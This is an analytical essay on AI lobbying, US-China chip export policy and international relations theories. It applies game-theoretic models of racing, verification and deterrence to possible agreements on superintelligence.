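Nvidia spent $4.9 million on lobbying in 2025, seven times as much as in 2024, and Meta spent over $26 million, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. In its report for January to March 2026, Nvidia (2026) declared another $1.29 million and named five lobbyists, four of whom had worked in Congress or the executive branch. They lobbied on three bills about chip exports and on the annual defence bill. They contacted the Commerce Department, the Treasury and the National Security Council, among others. One of the bills, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would let Congress block sales of advanced chips to China. It became part of the House's defence bill in July, and by September Nvidia and AMD were asking the White House to help remove or soften it, as Mills (2026) reported in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*.

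Anyone who counts only the lobbyists declared in these reports will miss some of the most important conversations. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026) describes a lobbying effort of nearly $10.5 million to protect the industry's sales to China. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, helped direct it through the Semiconductor Industry Association, where he was a board member. According to CBS's sources, he spoke to government officials, including Lutnick, several times a day. Teter is not among the five lobbyists in Nvidia's report. Leaving him out need not be improper, because a company only has to list an employee who spends at least a fifth of his time lobbying for it.

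Lobbying spending is also a poor predictor of who wins. Anthropic spent nearly $2 million between April and June 2026, with export controls among its main subjects, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). *OpenAI, Anthropic Surge to Record Lobbying Spending Ahead of Midterms* reports that Nvidia spent $1.25 million in the same quarter. Although Anthropic spent more, the Commerce Department ordered it in June to cut off foreign users.

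Nvidia had mixed success even under the same president. It lost its H20 sales in April 2025, days after Huang had reportedly dined at Trump's Florida club, and regained them in July. That autumn it asked to sell China a version of its newest generation of chips, but Trump refused after several senior advisers, reportedly including Secretary of State Marco Rubio, opposed the idea. In December, Nvidia won permission to sell the H200, and Congress left the GAIN AI Act out of the defence bill. The act would have given American buyers priority for chips, and Anthropic had lobbied on it, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). But the H200 rule then included a similar protection for American orders, so the act's supporters got part of what they wanted.

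Neoclassical realism fits this record better than the simple view that companies captured policy. Nvidia could win permission to sell older chips but not its best ones, as we would expect if fear of China limited what the government would allow and companies bargained within that limit. Nvidia also had powerful opponents at home, which liberals can cite in support of their own explanation, but many of those opponents objected because of China's strength, so their influence is partly evidence for realism.

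Moravcsik's distinction helps separate the two sales. Lutnick said in July 2025 that resuming H20 sales was part of an agreement over Chinese magnets. If so, the government changed its strategy under pressure from a rival, which realism explains well. The H200 decision came after the trade truce, and officials mentioned no new Chinese threat in public, so the influence of Nvidia and its allies in the White House explains it better than realism does.

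### Technology companies as power brokers

*When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, examines how technology companies used the idea of a race with China to win policies they wanted. It follows the argument through successive administrations and compares it with what those who made it stood to gain. Lu's companion article in Transformer draws on advertisements, congressional testimony, government contracts, donations and officials' previous jobs.

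The study found that companies used the same story to support opposite policies. Under Biden, the people closest to policy included former staff of Georgetown's CSET and others who worried that China might reach AGI first. They favoured keeping chips from China, as did Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who held similar views. Under Trump, investors and companies with a different outlook gained influence. Sriram Krishnan came to the White House from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios from Scale AI. David Sacks, also an investor, argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to build its own. Nvidia agreed, and said that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world".

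Companies also cited competition with China on matters that had little to do with it. OpenAI mentioned China more than thirty times in its advice on Trump's AI Action Plan, and used this competition to argue for relaxing copyright limits on training data. In 2017 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions from the government, but one official concluded that this was just a sales pitch.

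Previous jobs and donations are good evidence that companies had access, but weaker evidence that access changed a decision. Trump may have appointed people because he already agreed with them. Nvidia gave $1 million to his inauguration fund, but so did Microsoft and Amazon, which later wanted priority over Nvidia's Chinese customers. A study of successful arguments can also overstate companies' power unless it gives equal attention to the times officials ignored them. Transformer has a disclosed interest in the subject because its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded CSET and appears in the article as one of the influences on Biden's policy.

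The findings support liberal theory, since policy followed the coalition in power. But the companies chose the story of a race with China because officials were already worried about China, and a race with a much weaker country would not have won them contracts. Neoclassical realists can therefore accept most of the study. In their terms, China's rise created the demand for a response, and companies competed to decide what the response would be.

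### The European Union changes course

Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025) argue in *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War* that American, Chinese and European technology strategies all follow from features of each political system. The EU is a useful test because it changed course without as complete a change of government as Washington's.

The AI Act became law in August 2024. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. A spokesman for the European Commission said there would be no pause. In November the Commission proposed delaying the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as recruitment and credit scoring, by up to sixteen months, and simplifying some duties for smaller companies. The Commission had also promised €20 billion for a few very large computing centres, each with about 100,000 advanced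 chips. By June 2025 it had received 76 proposals for sites in sixteen countries.

Competition with the United States and China explains the computing centres well, but it explains the delay to the high-risk rules less well. The rules that most affect powerful AI models came into force on schedule in August 2025, and a government worried mainly about falling behind at the frontier should have relaxed those first. A realist who agrees with Ding could answer that the high-risk rules slow the spread of AI through the economy.

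Industry's demands fit the delay better, since the relief went largely to companies that sell AI for ordinary business uses or apply it themselves, and these companies had complained for years. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, cites a 2022 survey in which half of AI start-ups expected the Act to slow innovation and 16 percent were considering giving up AI development or moving abroad, though start-ups have an obvious reason to exaggerate while a law is being drafted. Tran also notes that the final Act allows disclosure only where "strictly necessary", a phrase it does not define, so companies had won some protection before the delay.

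But the Commission had practical reasons too. The technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late. In August 2025, Trump had also threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he disliked. Company lobbying, late standards and American pressure all came within the same few months, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

There is less evidence that the EU's self-image changed. In April 2025 the Commission published a plan to make Europe an "AI continent", a newer ambition than protecting rights. But it defended the delay as simplification that would keep the Act's protections. If European officials had stopped seeing the EU as a defender of rights, they would have had little need to say that the protections would remain.

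### Do the replies save the theories?

Realists can say that structure explains long-run patterns and was never meant to explain single decisions. The record gives them some support. In his first term, Trump blacklisted Huawei and pressed the Dutch government to keep ASML's best machines out of China. Biden went much further. In his second term, Trump allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China but kept the controls on chipmaking equipment and blocked the newest chips. Realism would be much harder to defend if any of these three administrations had let China have the best American technology, but all of them withheld it, despite having very different allies in business.

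This reply preserves realism but makes its predictions less specific. If realism predicts only that China will not get the best chips, it leaves open whether China will get the second-best ones, the question that divided Washington in 2025. The reply also becomes untestable if the long run has no end, because any exception can then count as temporary. Neoclassical realists use domestic politics to explain what realism leaves open, but Jeffrey Legro and Moravcsik objected in *Is Anybody Still a Realist?* (1999) that this borrows from rival theories while keeping the realist name. The objection is fair when a scholar cites Nvidia's influence after controls loosen and Congress's fears after they tighten. It has less force if the scholar specifies beforehand which groups matter and where the limit lies.

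Constructivists can reply that Americans disagree about what kind of country theirs is. The British International Studies Association (BISA) summarises research in which the American account of AI centres on keeping the country's leadership. Sacks and Amodei both want America to lead, but they disagree about whether a leader keeps its technology from rivals or gets the whole world to use it. The disagreement extends to the states. CERRE notes that California and New York have passed AI laws closer to Biden's approach than to Trump's.

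To explain who wins a contest over a state's identity, we need to look at elections, appointments and access to the president, all of which liberal theory already covers. Moravcsik's ideational version of liberal theory also allows for groups with competing identities, though he takes no position on where those identities come from. Constructivism therefore adds something only if shared ideas change what these groups want or limit what they can say.

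There is some evidence that identity limits what companies can say. Nvidia had an obvious commercial reason to sell to China, but it argued that sales would help America win. It evidently thought officials would not accept profit as a sufficient reason to supply a rival with better computers. This limit is real but loose, since both the ban and the sales were accepted as serving American leadership.

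The next change of president, in January 2029, will test these explanations better than more argument about 2025. If sales of the newest chips to China are still banned then, and the ban continues whoever wins, realists will have been right about the limit on what can be sold. If the terms for older chips change within months while China's position stays much the same, liberals will have the better explanation of policy on chips below that limit.

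## What each theory implies for cooperation

Whoever becomes American president in 2029 will have to decide whether an agreement with China on AI is worth signing, and Chinese leaders face the same choice about the United States. A realist would judge the agreement by how it changed the balance of power between the two countries and by what would happen without it. A constructivist would add that the same terms can seem safe or reckless depending on the partner. Political scientists have quantified parts of both arguments, which makes it easier to see where the two schools disagree.

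### The price of a partner's gain

In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), Joseph Grieco turned the realist worry about relative gains into a formula:

*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*)

Here *V* is what a state gains from an agreement, *W* is what its partner gains, and *k* is how much the state minds a gap between the two. *U* is what the agreement is worth to the state after accounting for that gap. A state with a *k* of zero cares only about its own gain. Grieco thought *k* was always above zero, even between allies.

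Suppose an agreement on AI is worth 5 to the United States and 7 to China, and having no agreement is worth 0. For the United States, *U* is 5 − 2*k*, so it refuses the agreement once *k* exceeds 2.5. If *k* is 1, *U* is 3 and the United States accepts. If *k* is 3, *U* is −1 and it refuses, even though the agreement would have left it better off in absolute terms.

Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, objected that Grieco had ignored what states face if they do not cooperate. A state may resent an ally that gains far more from an alliance, but it will still join if a common enemy would otherwise destroy it. Suppose that failing to agree on AI exposes both countries to a catastrophe with an expected loss of 10 each, such as a 10 percent chance of losing 100. The United States then gets −10 without an agreement and 5 − 2*k* with one, so it now accepts the agreement as long as *k*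 is below 7.5.

This result depends heavily on how likely officials think a catastrophe is. If they put the chance at 1 percent instead of 10, the expected loss falls to 1 and the United States refuses once *k* exceeds 3. The result also requires that the two countries expect to suffer about equally. If the United States would lose 10 in a catastrophe and China 20, its value in the formula is −10 + 10*k*, because a state that minds its rival's gains also welcomes its rival's losses. The United States would then refuse the agreement at any *k* above 1.25. An AI that nobody could control would presumably hurt both countries about equally, but a wave of AI-assisted crime might not.

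Lieshout also noticed that the formula is milder than Grieco's description of realism, in which a state declines an arrangement if its partner gains more. But if a state with a *k* of 0.7 gains 25 and its partner gains 60, the formula gives a positive result, 0.5, so the state accepts. The formula is probably more accurate, since governments do sign agreements that help their partners more than themselves.

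Robert Powell explained in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) why states' worry about gaps in gains might vary. The states in his model care only about their own gains, but they can go to war later. If war could be worth fighting, a state has to worry about its partner's larger gain, because the partner could use it to win. If war is too destructive to be worth fighting, the gap does little harm and the two can cooperate. In Grieco's terms, *k* depends on how usable force is, although Powell saw no need to assume that states dislike gaps in themselves.

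Grieco, Powell and Snidal later debated these models in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993). Grieco called Powell's model constructive but said it left out other reasons for sensitivity to relative gains. His own 1988 list of such reasons included whether the partner was a long-standing ally or an adversary. A constructivist would say this makes identity part of the realist formula.

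By Powell's argument, *k* should be fairly low between the United States and China because nuclear deterrence makes force almost unusable. If superintelligence could overcome that deterrent, which Fearon doubts, force would become usable again and *k* would rise. But an AI that powerful would also be especially dangerous if it escaped control, so the expected loss from having no agreement would rise too. Suppose *k* rises to 8. The United States refuses the agreement if the expected loss is 10, but accepts it if the loss is 15, because the limit is then 10. Realism alone does not predict whether *k* or the expected loss would rise faster.

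Governments can also change how the gains are divided. If China transferred 1 of its 7 to the United States, perhaps through a trade concession, each side would gain 6 and the United States would accept the agreement whatever the value of its *k*. The two would still have to agree on the size of the transfer, and the longer an agreement is likely to last, the more each side can gain by holding out for a better share.

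### From a prisoner's dilemma to a trust dilemma

Grieco's formula assumes that both sides keep the agreement. Under anarchy, each side must also consider whether the other will cheat. In the table, higher numbers are better for the state making the choice.

| What happens | Without a shared risk | With a shared cost of 2 if anyone races |
|---|---|---|
| **We race alone** | 4 | 2 |
| **Both restrain themselves** | 3 | 3 |
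| **Both race** | 2 | 0 |
| **We restrain ourselves alone** | 1 | −1 |

The first column of numbers describes a prisoner's dilemma. If the other side holds back, racing gives us 4 instead of 3, and if it races, racing gives us 2 instead of 1. Both sides therefore race and get 2, although both could have had 3 by holding back. A promise doesn't help, because each side would still do better by breaking it.

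The second column assumes that a race to superintelligence by either side brings a risk of disaster that costs both sides 2. We now do better by holding back if the other side does (3 rather than 2), but we still do better by racing if it races, which makes this a trust dilemma. If *p* is the probability that the other side holds back, restraint is worth 3*p* − (1 − *p*), or 4*p* − 1, and racing is worth 2*p*. Restraint is therefore better only if *p* is more than 50 percent.

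Restraint is worthwhile when *p* is greater than 1 divided by the shared loss. If the shared loss is 5, *p* must be above 20 percent. If it is 1 or less, the game remains a prisoner's dilemma. Structure mainly affects the payoffs, because the value of a lead depends on how strong each side is and what it could do to the other, while identity and norms mainly affect *p*.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman accept the assumption that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and argue that this makes racing to build it too dangerous to be worthwhile. The rival might attack before the project was finished, or the AI might escape control. Even if neither happened, the few people who controlled the AI could overpower the rest of their own country, so an American victory might end the liberal democracy it was supposed to protect. Katzke and Futerman assign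 a payoff of 10 to mutual restraint, 2 to racing alone, 1 to a mutual race and 0 to restraint alone. With these numbers, restraint is the better choice if the other side is more than about 11 percent likely to hold back. The threshold is this low because they assign such a high payoff to mutual restraint, which they did not measure.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin *Against racing to AGI* with a prisoner's dilemma. They lower the value of a mutual race because of its dangers, and the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because a lead might not be decisive. Racing alone is then worth no more than mutual restraint, so they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with their numbers, a state that sees even a small chance that its rival will race still does better by racing. They would get a trust dilemma if they lowered the value of racing alone further to account for the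 risk of disaster, as in the table above. Their better argument is that *p* is not fixed, because racing makes a rival more likely to race.

Root (2026) is more pessimistic in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. In the simplest version of this RAND paper's model, the United States and China choose only once. Mutual cooperation would bring the fastest economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage, since neither country can gain by changing course alone. Root then adds "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and pre-emptive strikes, and each addition makes the competition worse.

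The result for repeated rounds is surprising because, since Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), many scholars have thought that players who expect to meet again find it easier to cooperate. A likely difference is that Axelrod's players start each round as equals, whereas a state that wins one round of AI development may start the next one ahead. In Root's model, conditions for cooperation on keeping dangerous AI from spreading can appear once shared risks such as misuse and loss of control accumulate.

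### How much fear is enough?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, work out how bad a loss of control would have to be before states chose to pause. In their model, a state that races gains speed but accepts a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins. They set the value of a safe victory at 1 and measure the cost of losing control against it. For two equally capable states, their formulas give these thresholds:

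| Assumptions | A mutual pause is stable if losing control costs at least | Each pauses whatever the other does if it costs at least |
|---|---|---|
| **Winner takes all, fairly predictable race** | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| **Winner takes all, less predictable race** | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| **Smaller prize, fairly predictable race** | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Below the first threshold, both states race. Between the two thresholds, they are in a trust dilemma. Uncertainty helps because a state that cuts corners can be less sure that the extra speed will bring victory. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, by contrast, Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could make relations between the great powers more stable, which she calls "racing toward clarity".

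The model is less encouraging when one state is ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both moved at the same pace, and the other assumptions are those in the first row. Once the harm from losing control is about 1.4 times the value of the prize, the leader pauses whatever its rival does. The laggard keeps racing until the harm reaches about 3.6 times the value of the prize, even if the leader has stopped, because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up. An American pause might therefore fail to persuade the Chinese government to pause, even if it feared an AI disaster just as much.

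Roussel and colleagues think governments are becoming more afraid of losing control, and cite the Bletchley summit and the founding of safety institutes as evidence. That was a fair reading of 2023 and 2024, but Washington and London have since dropped "safety" from their institutes' names. Two of the researchers also work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The evidence matters for judging whether governments have reached the paper's thresholds, but the thresholds themselves don't depend on it.

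### Verification

For a realist, the most obvious way to reach an agreement is to verify compliance, so that neither side has to rely on the other's goodwill. Katzke and Futerman imagine that Washington sees a 10 percent risk of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 percent risk that China will build one if Washington holds back, which it considers just as bad. A realist would expect Washington to build it. If inspections cut the risk of China building one to 5 percent, holding back would become the safer choice, although inspectors could still miss some cheating.

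In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because monitoring must reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing enough to help an attacker, and it seldom does both. The 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet medium-range missiles is an example of a good compromise. At a factory in Votkinsk, American inspectors could x-ray canisters leaving the gates to check for banned missiles, but they were not allowed to walk through the workshops.

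Katzke and Futerman agree that this problem rules out arms control for AI in general, but are more hopeful about arms control for superintelligence. A project to build it would need enormous data centres visible to satellites, and states could keep these separate from the computers that run military AI. Auditors, whistleblowers and chips that record their own use could provide further evidence.

They admit that this would become harder if developers could spread training over many small sites or needed much less compute. A more immediate problem is that companies have done the largest training runs so far for commercial reasons. An inspector can measure how much computation a run uses, but can't easily tell whether it is meant to produce a better office assistant or a superintelligence. A limit on the size of training runs is therefore easier to verify than a ban on superintelligence, although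 it would also stop some useful projects.

Inspectors also cannot punish cheating. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish verification, which lets a government detect cheating by its rival, from enforcement, which makes cheating less attractive. They found few concrete proposals for enforcement beyond severe economic sanctions. In a trust dilemma, the prospect that the other side will resume racing may be enough to deter cheating, but only if inspectors discover the violation before the cheater has built a large lead.

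### Reassurance

A government can also try to show that its rival has nothing to fear. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could promise not to use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, which the paper calls "trampling". The aim is to protect Americans, because China might attack first if it expected trampling.

Promises that carry no penalty if broken would not be enough. The president could make a public commitment, so that breaking it would damage America's reputation. But American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, and the gains from domination could far exceed the value of a good reputation. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. A country's behaviour while others can resist it may reveal little about what it would do when they could not.

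They also describe a "type shift" problem, in which a state's aims change. A new government can want different things, and great power can change what the same leaders want. Game theorists usually assume instead that a state has a fixed type, such as peaceful or aggressive, that others try to discover. The problem is close to Mearsheimer's point that nobody can know a state's future intentions, and to Wendt's point that identities change, though Wendt thought they could change for the better.

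The strongest measures would make it difficult for the United States to trample other countries' sovereignty, not just damage its reputation if it did. For example, developers could write respect for that sovereignty into the documents that govern how a model behaves, or design hardware that prevents an AI from gaining certain abilities. Such measures would also have to cover private companies. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military writers who treated AlphaGo, a Go-playing program from a laboratory owned by Google's parent company, as evidence of American state power.

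Patell and Guest concede that these steps would probably not fully reassure a rival that was certain the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage and would use it. But real governments are uncertain on both points, so a modest change in their beliefs might prevent an attack. Reassurance is therefore more useful early in a competition than at the end.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues would rely on threats instead. Under what they call mutual assured AI malfunction, any state that made an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence could expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might begin with spies or cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. The name deliberately recalls the nuclear deterrence term "mutual assured destruction".

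In the trust dilemma above, this threat lowers the value of racing alone. If that value fell from 2 to 1, restraint would be worthwhile when *p* was above a third instead of a half. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore regard the threat of sabotage as a source of stability. Root treats actual sabotage as the bad result of two states failing to cooperate. Both could be right, since states don't have to carry out the threat if it deters racing.

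The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weaker than the name suggests. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack that is hard to mistake for anything else, whereas sabotage of an AI project would have to come before any attack, when the target might still be an ordinary data centre. This is partly why Rendall and colleagues doubt that leaders would start a war over an AI project. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney state their conclusion in the title of their 2025 essay, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

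Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that sabotage can only delay progress. Researchers would keep finding more efficient methods and making better chips, and might eventually no longer need huge data centres that a rival could attack. If developers also learned to keep out spies and hackers, rivals could threaten them only with missiles. A government might then strike a building because it wrongly believed a rival was training a dangerous model there, and start a nuclear crisis. Even so, the two philosophers do not reject deterrence entirely, because a delay could give researchers time to make AI safer.

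They also point out that the scheme works only if each of the main governments already believes that superintelligence would be decisive or extremely dangerous, and expects the others to act on the same belief. A government that regarded superintelligence as science fiction would not understand why anyone was threatening its data centres. The most forceful realist route therefore depends on a shared belief, which constructivists are better equipped to explain. The scheme may also interfere with verification, since inspectors need to know where the data centres are and a government that expects sabotage has a reason to hide them.

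Other researchers want to make losing the race less frightening. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI systems more resilient and prepare to counter an adversary's AI, without trying to win the race or slow it. In the trust dilemma, such preparations leave a government better off if it holds back and its rival does not, so it needs less confidence that the rival will hold back too. An offensive realist would doubt that any defence could be good enough against a true superintelligence.

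### Experts, repeated contact and taboos

Constructivists focus more on how governments form the beliefs in these models. In 1992 Peter Haas used the term "epistemic community" for a network of experts who share an understanding of a problem and advise governments on it. Such experts can change officials' views of how dangerous a technology is, and so change the payoffs that realists take as their starting point.

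In *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992), Emanuel Adler uses this idea to explain the 1972 treaty that limited American and Soviet missile defences. American strategists had concluded that defences were dangerous because they would drive the other side to build more missiles. When Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, made this argument to the Soviet premier in 1967, the premier angrily replied that defence was moral and attack was not. Scientists from the two countries kept discussing the argument at private meetings, and the Soviet Union signed the treaty five years later.

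A realist can point out that Moscow had good reason to want a limit, because the United States had by then started to build its own defences and the Soviet system worked poorly. But Moscow still had to see defences as part of the problem, and the experts had helped it do so.

AI scientists have tried to do something similar. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers agreed on several red lines, including that no AI should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. But experts disagree about the danger much more than Adler's strategists did, so a government that would rather race can easily find respectable scientists to reassure it. In the survey data that Roussel and colleagues use, between 38 and 51 percent of AI researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance to disasters as bad as human extinction.

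Repeated contact might change *p* even if it does not change the payoffs. Officials who meet regularly learn whether their counterparts keep small promises, and the US-China incident channel could give American and Chinese officials some of that experience. Constructivists think contact can also change what a government wants. China signed the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests although it had carried out 45 tests and the United States more than a thousand. Alastair Iain Johnston's *Social States* (2008) argues that Beijing accepted this disadvantage partly because refusing would have hurt its standing as a responsible power. China did finish a last series of tests before it signed, as a realist would have expected.

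A taboo would go further, because officials would refuse to race even when they thought they could get away with it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and the public strongly supported it. In a poll by the same institute, 64 percent of Americans thought developers should wait for proof of safety. That support is useful, but people who answer a poll don't have to give anything up. It also helped the nuclear and chemical taboos that everyone could tell when an army had used the weapon, whereas nobody can yet say when training a model becomes an attempt to build superintelligence.

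The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows that a norm alone can fail to restrain a great power. It banned a class of weapons that most people found repulsive, but it provided for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. Moscow's secrecy suggests that it recognised the norm, but that recognition did not make the weapons less dangerous.

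### Agreements each theory considers feasible

| Agreement | Realists | Constructivists |
|---|---|---|
| **Warnings about AI accidents** | Feasible, because neither side gains an advantage. | Feasible, and regular use may build trust. |
| **Keeping dangerous models from terrorists and criminals** | Feasible if both give up about as much. | Feasible if both accept a duty to control what their companies release. |
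| **Human control of nuclear launches** | Feasible until one side thinks automation would save its deterrent. | Feasible, and the best candidate for a taboo. |
| **Sharing safety research** | *Defensive:* feasible for methods that mainly prevent accidents. *Offensive:* rarely feasible. | Feasible, with scientists leading the way. |
| **A limit on the largest training runs** | *Defensive:* feasible with inspections and a large shared risk. *Offensive:* the leader will probably refuse. | Feasible only after officials in both countries come to see such runs as reckless. |

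A realist would probably be most confident about the second agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union were bitter rivals when they negotiated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, but both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Such an agreement leaves the partners in the same position relative to each other and keeps both ahead of everyone else, so the gap in Grieco's formula is small.

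For AI, the gap might be larger. An agreement to keep dangerous models from terrorists would have to limit the release of model weights. The leading American companies would give up little, because their best models are already closed. Chinese companies would lose one of their main ways of winning users abroad, and Beijing might reasonably ask for something in return, most obviously easier access to American chips. Many in Congress would regard that access as a worse danger than the one the agreement was meant to prevent.
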